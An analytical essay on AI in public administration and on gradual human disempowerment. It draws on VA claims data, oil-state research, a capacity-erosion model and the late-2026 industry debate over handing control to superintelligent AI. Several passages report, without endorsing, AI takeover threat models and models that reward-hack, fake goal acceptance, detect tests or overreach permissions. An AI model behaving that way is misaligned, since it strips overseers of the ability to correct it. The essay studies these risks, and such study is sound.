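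KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, into cases in which VA failed to collect the evidence a veteran needed. VA counted about 66,000 such errors in fiscal 2021 and 329,000 in fiscal 2026. It records them only when a veteran appeals, so there may be many more. VA denies that its automated tool causes errors and says the count rose because veterans took four times as many refusals to a senior reviewer in 2026 as in 2020. That would explain much of the increase, since four times 66,000 is 264,000, but not why reviewers also sent back a larger share of decisions, 35% compared with 23%. Still, people who ask for a review are not a random sample, and VA's statistics don't separate the tool's mistakes from those of staff.

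It is also hard to say how much of the speed is due to the tool. By April 2026 it was handling up to 50,000 claims a month, roughly a fifth of VA's total. Gallucci's *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, written for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, also credits extra staff, compulsory overtime and electronic records. VA had expected much of the improvement in any case. In October 2022 it projected that the backlog would peak at about 450,000 claims, then fall to roughly 100,000 by early 2025, according to the House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Takano’s Remarks at Hearing on VA Disability Claims Backlog* (2026).

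These figures do not prove decoupling either. VA has missed some of its targets, including 96% accuracy by issue and, narrowly, its 2026 backlog goal. Accuracy by claim has risen from about 79% in 2024, and veterans want quick decisions as well as correct ones. VA refused 39% of claims in late 2025, up from 35% in fiscal 2024, but the claims may have changed. One VA system that does decide cases by fixed rules, for the families of dead veterans, has erred in the claimants' favour. *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the inspector general found at least $2.7 million in wrong approvals over a year and no wrongful refusals.

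The evidence for decoupling would be much stronger if the inspector general's error rate kept rising while VA's own accuracy score improved, without VA changing how it works. Keller's figure in *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*, that veterans appeal 3.2% of decisions to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, needs care because it leaves out veterans who ask for a senior reviewer instead. Those reviews are where the errors in collecting evidence have been turning up.

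### Lower expectations

A system might also meet its targets by changing what people ask for. Suppose a benefits agency puts a chatbot in front of its application form, and the chatbot tells anyone with a complicated case that they probably don't qualify. Fewer people apply, and the remaining applicants have simple cases, so decisions become faster and more accurate. The people the chatbot discouraged don't complain, because they believe they had no right to the money.

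*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that about half of the people eligible for SNAP wrongly think they are not. This presumably refers to eligible people who don't receive SNAP, since recipients would hardly think themselves ineligible. Another 27% of likely eligible people who don't take part mention stigma. These beliefs came from complicated rules and old attitudes rather than AI, but an agency that counted only applications would mistake the resulting lack of applications for a lack of need.

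Satisfaction surveys wouldn't solve this, because people who expect little are easier to satisfy. Brookings also warns that training a model on people's ratings can teach it to win their approval at the expense of the truth. An agency could test whether the system lowers people's expectations by introducing it in some districts a year before others. It would then ask residents everywhere what they thought they were entitled to and compare their answers with the law. If people in the early districts underestimated their rights more, the system would be lowering demand instead of meeting it.

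### Values from one date

A model that isn't updated can keep applying old standards as people's lives change. For example, a model might learn from officials' decisions in 2026 what counts as a good excuse for missing a job interview. By 2040, far more people might be caring for elderly parents, and most of the public might consider that a good excuse. The model would still reject it, quickly and consistently, and would still score perfectly on its original test cases. Human officials would probably have changed their minds along with the public, even if nobody had amended the guidance.

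*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) draws on a long line of safety research to argue that systems must stay open to interruption and correction instead of persisting in fixed goals. But some values ought to be hard to change. A right to a hearing is worth little if it disappears when claimants become unpopular, and public opinion can become more prejudiced as well as less. A system should therefore let people change its decisions through a recognised procedure, as voters do when they elect a parliament that amends the law, rather than simply follow the latest poll.

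An agency could detect outdated values in a system by giving the same cases to it and to a new panel of officials and citizens every few years, and checking whether their answers increasingly differ. It should also check whether the system's decisions change after lawmakers change a rule. If they barely change, the system's training is overriding the new law.

### Consultation that changes nothing

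An agency can ask people what they want and ignore the answers. It might invite comments on a new rule, have an AI summarise 40,000 submissions fairly, and then adopt its original draft. If it did this every time, it could still meet any target for the number of people consulted.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a definition of accountability with three requirements: others can observe what an authority does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. A consultation may provide plenty of information and debate without leading to any consequences. The paper treats accountability as one of six separate conditions for legitimate authority, so doing well on the other five doesn't make up for lacking it.

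US federal agencies are supposed to consult outside groups about the forms people fill in for benefits, and to explain any resulting changes. These explanations give outsiders something to check. GAO reviewed 51 of the most burdensome sets of forms and found that agencies had not fully followed the guidance that includes these steps.

A single unchanged draft proves little, because the draft may have been good or the objections poor. Researchers could compare drafts with final rules over many consultations and try to trace each change to a submission. If an AI system makes the recommendation, the agency can also test the system more directly by running it again on altered submissions, in which most people take the opposite view and give good reasons, to see whether the recommendation changes.

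### Would better objectives be enough?

One could argue that poorly chosen targets cause all these problems. If the benefits office had also counted entitled people left unpaid, its combined total of mistakes would have risen from 8,500 to 28,000, and the new rules would not have looked like a success. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools* (2026), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, argues for targets of this kind. It praises Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to shorten waiting times and issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period.

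Better targets would prevent many cases in which a system meets its targets but stops serving people, and even an imperfect target can lead to real improvement. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes a simulation in which AI review alone brought 19 jurisdictions down to their payment-error target by finding mistakes, not by discouraging applicants. The number ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which kinds of mistakes the AI could detect.

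But every new measure can also fail. A licensing office could issue more licences by checking applicants less carefully. Counting entitled people who never applied requires expensive surveys, and an agency short of money may cut those first. If a system has lowered people's expectations, a target based on their stated wishes will reward it for doing so.

Someone also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. The stricter document rules stopped 3,000 wrong payments but denied 22,500 entitled people their benefit, so they are an improvement only for someone who considers a wrong payment more than 7.5 times as bad as an unpaid entitlement. A minister who thought it ten times as bad would keep the rules. Data cannot settle that disagreement. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes alignment from legitimacy. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives,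 while legitimacy concerns who had the right to set them and whether the public accepts that authority, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* also discusses a more ambitious idea, which is to build systems that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from them. This would help most with outdated values. It would do less for the 27,000 people in the benefits example, because a system can't learn from people it never hears from unless somebody seeks them out.

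### Human agencies do it too

Decoupling doesn't require AI. Meyer and Rowan described public services that avoided data about their own effectiveness almost 50 years ago, and VA was trading accuracy for speed long before it had its new tool. GAO found that VA decided 481,000 claims in fiscal 2001 and 797,000 in fiscal 2002, while accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. An extra question in the second year's quality check may explain some of the fall. If these rates held for all decisions, VA made almost 100,000 more wrong decisions in the second year, but also over 200,000 more correct ones, so deciding faster may have helped more veterans than it harmed.

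The pressures at VA today also fall largely on people. Staff told NOTUS that they can lose their jobs for missing quotas. Managers promised an extra day off and ten days of telework if the agency met its backlog goal. In a survey commissioned by a union chapter, 97% of the appeals board's attorneys said that new quotas had made errors more likely. Replacing these employees with software that didn't fear dismissal might improve some decisions.

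People have had a long time to develop remedies for this problem in human agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) points out that administrative law already deals with agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them and may drift from their original goals. It has rules about what a legislature may delegate and what procedures an agency must follow. Caputo thinks these rules offer lessons for delegating to AI.

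Those remedies depend partly on staff who can object or call a journalist, as several VA employees did. An AI system that met the same quotas would do neither unless its designers gave it a way to raise concerns and someone else was required to listen. But an auditor can give an AI system 10,000 invented applications overnight, changing one detail at a time, to find out which details affect its decisions, which isn't possible with a human office. Governments have also needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and this has given human agencies a reason to correct themselves beyond any formal target.

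## Would a state that does not need its people still serve them?

Misleading targets can make a single agency stop serving the public, but the wider government has had a reason to correct this because it needs people's work, taxes and cooperation. This need is called *implicit dependence*, and even a dictator who holds no elections has some of it. If AI removed that need, a government could keep all its elections and courts and still lose much of its reason to care what happens to the public.

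*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to states, and to economies and cultures as well. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in one role after another. It can happen even if no AI seizes power and each system does exactly what its owner asked.

### The argument for states

The argument has four premises:

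1. States serve people partly because they need them. They need taxes, recruits and officials, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced.
2. AI can supply all of this. Taxes on AI companies can replace taxes on wages, machines can do the work of soldiers and police, and software can apply the law.
3. Governments will want to make the change. AI is cheaper and faster than human officials and doesn't challenge its superiors out of conviction, and a country that refuses to use it may fall behind its rivals.
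4. Once the need has gone, votes and other formal rights may not hold a state to its people's interests.

Suppose a training programme costs €100 million a year and raises wages by €400 million. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets €120 million back in tax, so even a finance minister who doesn't care about the trainees would keep the programme. If AI does most of the work and the same training raises wages by only €40 million, the state gets €12 million back and loses €88 million a year. The programme then survives only if somebody in power wants people to have it.

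Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They come from the population, so a government that mistreats their families risks a coup or being left undefended in a revolt. They can also refuse particular orders. Officials have a similar but less visible power, because they use judgement when they apply the law.

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, makes much the same argument in *These Parchment Barriers*, which gives his own views and not the company's. He writes that a state may no longer have to bargain with the public if it automates its forces and draws its revenue from data centres.

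### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but have less and less influence over the state compared with everything else that steers it. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Citizens would still vote, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. An oversight board might need another AI to check the answers.

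In *absolute disempowerment*, people lose basic freedoms, or can't get enough food, land or energy. The state pursues its own survival and treats human decisions as a security risk. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, because keeping people alive takes resources that AI systems could use for something else.

The difference is easiest to see with money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 80 of them. Decades later, it produces 1,600 units and people receive 160. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 80% to 10%. They might be happy with that, but the worry is that people with so little influence couldn't do much if the state later began to take the 160 away.

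### The evidence from oil states

No state has yet managed without its people. The closest cases are *rentier states*, which rely largely on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that can ignore their citizens, and add that oil money can keep elites and the army loyal. Their only support for this is a book from 1987, and they don't test whether oil is the cause.

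The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for other differences between countries. He also found tentative support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy. But oil money can also pay for repression, so dependence on taxpayers may be only part of the explanation.

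Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed that oil makes countries less democratic. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, and so end up both undemocratic and reliant on oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and many of their tests linked greater reliance to more democracy.

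Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole history of oil obscures a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments gained control of it in that decade, and only after that did oil make a move to democracy less likely. If this is right, oil's effect depends on whether the state itself gets the money, as the argument about AI would predict. But it remains unsettled whether oil causes this effect, and the effect isn't automatic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

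The evidence also points more to a loss of influence than to poverty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats the comparison with rentier states and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That can't be right for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. Their people are closer to relative disempowerment, since they have a decent living but little say in how they are governed.

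Oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, though, and their rulers may share the oil money because they fear a revolt. Oil states are therefore a test of only the part of the argument about taxes. A state that needed neither its people's taxes nor human police would depend on its people less than any oil state has.

The Gulf states are also a problem for the first premise in its simplest form. Their economies rely on migrant workers, who have few rights because anyone who complains is easy to send home and replace. Slave owners also needed the people they enslaved. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse, and it can also give a state a reason to control them. Kulveit and colleagues present public schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, but one of the works they cite for this, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022),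 argues that states built mass school systems to teach obedience after outbreaks of violence. Kulveit and colleagues do, however, credit state investment in education and the rule of law with helping to bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

### Can AI replace taxpayers, soldiers and officials?

Governments still depend heavily on people's wages, which have stayed at about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Irwin and colleagues give a formula, from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of the whole economy:

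(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46% of the economy. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to under 10%. A government that spends 40% of national income could in principle fund itself from wage taxes in the first case, but would have to get most of its money elsewhere in the second.

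Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of this revenue with a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for language models. Only final customers would pay it, so the state would still have some interest in people who could afford AI services. But if most of those customers lived on state payments, they would have little bargaining power.

AI may replace tax clerks well before it replaces riot police, whose work is partly physical. Until the police are replaced too, a government that gets its revenue from data centres still has to keep them and their families content. But an automated force obeys whoever controls its software, which might include somebody who has given it a hidden loyalty.

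Competition could push even reluctant governments to automate their armed forces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, as Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Such weapons might protect a country from its enemies but also remove one of its people's protections against their own government.

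The United Arab Emirates already plans to use AI agents in half of government operations. Its ministers chose this for speed and quality, with no apparent wish to free themselves from the public. But a state may stop serving people it no longer needs even if it adopted AI for good reasons.

### Would votes be enough?

Pensioners are the obvious difficulty for the last premise. Most neither work nor serve in the army, and they pay less tax than when they had jobs. Yet few parties dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers. If votes alone protect pensioners, votes might protect everyone else too.

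But pensioners live in states that still need other people. Their working children would be furious if the payments stopped, and most workers expect to retire one day. A leader who ignored an election result would need soldiers and officials willing to obey. If nobody could strike, withhold taxes or refuse an order, the people running the government could ignore an election result whenever they chose. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who asked whether limits written on parchment would be enough to restrain power.

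A government could try to secure people's independence in advance by giving everyone investments in the AI economy. Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has suggested making people live on the returns without selling the investments, so that the state would not have to hand out money every year. Kulveit objects that property also depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson replies that property already depends on the state. That is true, but someone who can work survives losing their savings much more easily than someone who can't.

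Kulveit and colleagues describe a related problem with payments from the state. If a government taxed AI and supported everyone from the proceeds, people would have enough income but would depend more on the government. Because the state would no longer live on workers' taxes, they would lose their economic influence over it, and it would gain economic influence over them.

People might also use AI representatives to follow politics and bargain on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing these, but Kulveit has since argued that they wouldn't be enough, because governments and large companies would have representatives too and could pay for far more computing power than citizens could.

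### Who would lose power?

Davidson accepts much of the argument as it applies to ordinary citizens. He agrees that if their work loses its value, states have less reason to look after them, and power may become concentrated among business owners and officials. But he doubts that the people at the top would also lose power if AI is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what the people it serves want.

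Davidson's reasoning is that a fairly small number of people run the leading states and AI companies. Honest and extremely capable AI advisers would warn these leaders if they were about to lose control, and the leaders would have every reason to prevent it. His rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. When he tried to make the best case for the opposite view, he found it more convincing than he had expected.

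Kulveit answers that formal power doesn't always remain real power. Medieval kings had a large say in what taxes were collected and could spend the money. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has those powers. Similarly, a president might sign whatever the government's AI systems prepared.

The example is less gradual than it sounds. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in conflicts with Parliament, so later kings had good reason to give way. Parliament had power over Charles because he needed it to approve taxes. The history therefore supports Kulveit's point about implicit dependence, but it is a poor illustration of power slipping away unnoticed.

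Kulveit also asks whom the government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, no one person would have much power, and officials would approve what it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why the leaders in the institutional case wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, or why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Neither question has a good answer yet. The answers depend largely on whether "the state" means its constitution or the targets and habits of its agencies.

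This disagreement matters less than it seems for somebody who needs housing benefit, because she has lost her influence whether forty people control the state or nobody does. But it matters a great deal for prevention, since limits on what one leader can do with AI would help against a small ruling group but not against a drift that nobody directs.

Davidson also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better and give them more of what they want, so refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. This argument is strong for any single decision, such as which bridge to repair first, but harder to apply to government as a whole, because the public would need a way to check whether the AI was still aligned and to take back control if it wasn't.

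He thinks people would have time to respond as the problems appeared, unlike in a coup, and could use AI to help. That seems right for the early stages. It is less reassuring if the people who notice the problems first have already lost their influence.

### Losing power and still prospering

Groups have lost power before without becoming worse off. Britain's aristocrats lost much of their influence to industrialists in the nineteenth century, but many kept their houses, and economic growth gave them comforts that earlier dukes never had. Most people don't regard the change as a tragedy. Some argue that people could similarly live off their property and trade with a much more productive AI economy, as retired people live off savings today. Some of them add that AI systems might have interests of their own that deserve weight.

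Kulveit and colleagues mention the same aristocrats, citing Beren Millidge, as evidence that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. Both readings are correct, because the aristocrats lost influence but kept much of their wealth. They could keep it because the industrialists who overtook them also owned property and wanted the law to protect it. In 1917, Russian aristocrats lost power to people who didn't want the law to protect private property, and many lost everything.

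Whether people would prosper after losing relative power therefore depends on who or what gained it. An AI-run state might protect human property because its own dealings relied on the same laws, or because its designers had made it care about people. But it might also be easy for such a state to write separate rules for humans. The British case shows that a comfortable decline is possible, but not how likely it is.

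### A forecast of 15 to 20 years

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) gives dates for the loss of human control. *Policy myopia* is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select information that attracts attention would make this habit worse. Agencies would then move their experts from prevention to emergencies and leave more decisions to AI, and the remaining staff would lose the skill to challenge it. Meanwhile, the AI would keep applying values as they stood when someone specified them.

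The core of the model is one equation for human capacity, C, which means an institution's ability to question and change what the AI recommends:

next year's C = this year's C × (1 − δD − α).

D is the share of decisions left to AI. The erosion rate δ is how much capacity delegation destroys each year, and α is the extra loss in years when people don't use their skills. (This α is not capital's share of income.) Sahoo assumes that below some threshold, rebuilding capacity costs more than any institution will pay. In the baseline, δ is 8% and α is 9%, and capacity falls below the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as registers in which people can contest decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years.

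The dates depend almost entirely on the assumed rates. The last two columns of this table show the equation's results when all decisions are left to AI from the first year.

| Scenario | δ and α | Sahoo's time to the threshold | Time to lose half | Time to lose nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% and 2% | 40 to 50 years | 14 years | 45 years |
| Baseline | 8% and 9% | 15 to 20 years | 4 years | 12 years |
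| Fast | 15% and 15% | 8 to 12 years | 2 years | 6 years |

The threshold matters as much as the rates. In the baseline, capacity becomes irrecoverable after about 4 years if the threshold is half of the original level, and after about 12 years if it is a tenth.

Sahoo takes comfort from the fact that all three scenarios reach the threshold, and treats this as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the parameters. But the equation makes it inevitable. It multiplies capacity by a number below 1 every year and has no term for hiring, training or relearning, so capacity can never grow. Suppose an institution regained 5% of its missing capacity each year. In the baseline, capacity would then settle at

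0.05 / (0.05 + 0.17) ≈ 23%

of its original level instead of falling towards zero. With a threshold of a tenth, the institution would never cross it. Sahoo also reports that a full redesign of government, with protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, would let capacity recover. The equation can't produce a recovery, so that result must come from some further assumption.

The evidence for the rates is weak too. It comes from areas such as outsourced manufacturing, privatised prisons and laboratory studies of memory. *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* is one source cited for skills fading by 10% to 20% a month, but it is about short-term memory and argues against decay over time.

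As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total federal budget of about $175 billion in both years, but the actual budget is trillions of dollars. Even correct figures would show only that prevention lost funding after a financial crisis, long before AI could have taken over spending decisions.

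The idea behind the model is still plausible, since people lose skills they don't use and agencies neglect prevention. But the figure of 15 to 20 years shouldn't guide planning. A useful forecast would need measurements from real agencies, such as how often staff challenge an AI's recommendations and whether new staff can learn to do so.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to *superintelligent* AI (AI far more capable than any human). Mills reported on 25 November, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, that some of the company's employees believe humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. These employees argue, as Davidson does, that if AI can prevent deaths better than any person, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or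 even unethical.

Mills also collected some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he said people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. But he has also said people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

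Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, a society shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for them. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

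Rivals had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman strongly disagree with a gradual handover. Altman added that companies would have to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, and allow for competitive pressure.

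OpenAI's statements fit this position better than its plans do. In a post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and chief researcher Jakub Pachocki wrote that people should keep deciding "what is worth doing", but the same post lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

Ball thinks many people in the industry expect human control to end but rarely say so. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay in which he again speaks for himself, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. Human managers would only slow it down, so competition would push its owners to stop interfering. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that none of the AI companies has a stable alternative to handing control to AI, and that every plan for avoiding this is at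 least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

Amodei's defence relies on distinguishing governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works well for those examples, but deciding a housing benefit claim is both a particular task and an act of government. A state could automate a thousand such tasks one at a time, each for a good reason, without anyone proposing to hand over governance. Kulveit's argument describes this process, so rejecting a handover, as all three companies' leaders do, doesn't answer it.

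The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The announcement lists four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

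Burnham acted partly on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute found no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be enough for much more capable systems. Agreement among the G20 may be difficult. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham with President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

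A rule that humans must control AI doesn't specify which humans. A government could comply fully if a dozen people could switch the systems off, even if it no longer needed anyone else's taxes, work or consent. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. That would protect people only if elections still restrained a government that could manage without its voters.

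## Noticing, contesting and reversing a failure

People control a governing system only if somebody can notice its wrong decisions, those affected can challenge them, and the institution can undo them. Human officials also make mistakes that are hard to find and slow to correct, so an AI system should be compared with the officials it would replace.

### Can overseers tell when a decision is wrong?

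Democracies already rely on experts whom few people fully understand. A central bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its governor answers questions in parliament, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are vague, members of parliament can still ask why prices rose by 6% when the target was 2%, and politicians may not reappoint a governor who answers poorly. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that such checks work separately only because the overseers can judge the bank's performance for themselves.

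If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, Parliament could read its reasoning but not follow it, question it but not judge the answers, and replace it but not know whether the replacement was better. These checks would fail together because they all depend on overseers understanding the system, just as agencies that share one model wrongly refuse the same people.

Rost makes this argument about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, and accepts that having several AI systems check one another might change the result. One objection is that such a ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This reply is only partly convincing, because an AI that people by definition can't understand will always fail a test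 that requires them to understand it.

A caseworker who has the file and enough time can work out whether a housing benefit claim was rightly refused, however advanced the system that refused it. Rost's argument matters more for systems that set rules, such as one that chooses the income limit from a forecast of the whole economy. Secrecy is a separate problem from incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is hard to examine because its developer claims trade-secret protection. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if the developer disclosed how it works.

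In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost compares six ways of governing AI and suggests that disclosure stops being enough for the most advanced models, because they can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. But Rost rated the six cases alone. The most capable models also have some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so the comparison can't show whether disclosure falls short because of the models or the institutions.

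Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues nearly the opposite. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know her real reasons, because people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgement. Agencies make her write reasons down, and courts check what she wrote. With a model, researchers can examine the internal workings, and may one day be able to see whether it really considered the claimant's evidence. Training also acts directly on a model's objectives, while an agency can influence an official's objectives only through pay, promotion and discipline. Because another copy of a model costs little to run, an AI auditor could examine every decision instead of a sample.

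Caputo acknowledges gaps in this case. Models sometimes exploit flaws in the way developers reward them, learn a different goal from the intended one, or only pretend to have accepted the intended goal. Methods for examining their workings still give limited insight, and AI auditors may have biases of their own. Caputo also says the proposal would fail if the cost of auditing models grew as fast as their complexity, because the audits would just become another layer of paperwork.

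The two arguments differ mainly over whether the tools for examining models will keep up with the models. The experiment in which teams looked for a hidden aim in a model supports Caputo only if auditors have access to the model's internals or training data, because the one team that failed had neither. An AI system may therefore be easier to inspect than a human official for an auditor with full access, but harder for an agency that rents the model from a secretive supplier.

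### Do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

In practice, institutions mostly rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. The share that reviewers catch is

share of errors that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer recognises.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on the use of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Suppose a benefits system passes on the 10% of claims it is least sure about, and reviewers recognise 75% of the errors they see. If errors are spread evenly across claims, reviewers catch 7.5% of them. If a false sentence in the policy document makes the system refuse valid claims with high confidence, reviewers catch none of those refusals because the system doesn't pass them on.

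Experiments mostly measure how well people recognise errors in front of them, and people often do this poorly even without AI. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling without a hearing. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for instance because the debt was too old, and reduced the amount in 10%. In 32%, the creditor should have corrected errors before the court granted the request. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for a refusal, but the court had rejected none on those grounds.

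Worledge and colleagues then tested an AI assistant on 66 law students. The assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Students working alone rejected 73% of the cases that a court should refuse, and students with the assistant rejected 82%, but the sample included only 11 evaluations of such cases, so the difference is a single evaluation. The share of cases in which students noticed that a creditor had asked for too much money rose from 61% to 94% with the assistant. Assisted students also needed about a quarter less time per requirement.

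The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided. The quotations probably helped, because checking a quoted date is faster than finding it in 55 pages. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes a similar difference in food benefits. Reviewers given a list of risky cases have to search for problems that may not exist, while an AI flag can specify the suspected mistake. The simulation assumes that checking such a flag takes five minutes.

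A much larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, others from one that ignored both, and the researchers told them which kind they had. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

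The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But the discriminatory AI, which favoured men and Germans, pushed their choices against women and Italians. People who decided without any AI had favoured women. The professionals' own preferences affected whom they chose about as much with an AI as without one. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

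This result weakens a popular test of human review. Caputo suggests monitoring how often each official overrides the AI, and treating an official who never does as evidence that nobody is really reviewing. That test would expose rubber-stamping, but the professionals in this experiment would have passed it easily. An agency would learn more by slipping, say, 200 wrong recommendations into the normal workload and counting how many each office catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding the AI doesn't hurt their careers when managers measure them by speed.

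*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people who had to approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. They approved between 40% and 67% of the requests that went too far, depending on how the permissions worked, and the rate was highest among people who had written their own rules for the agent.

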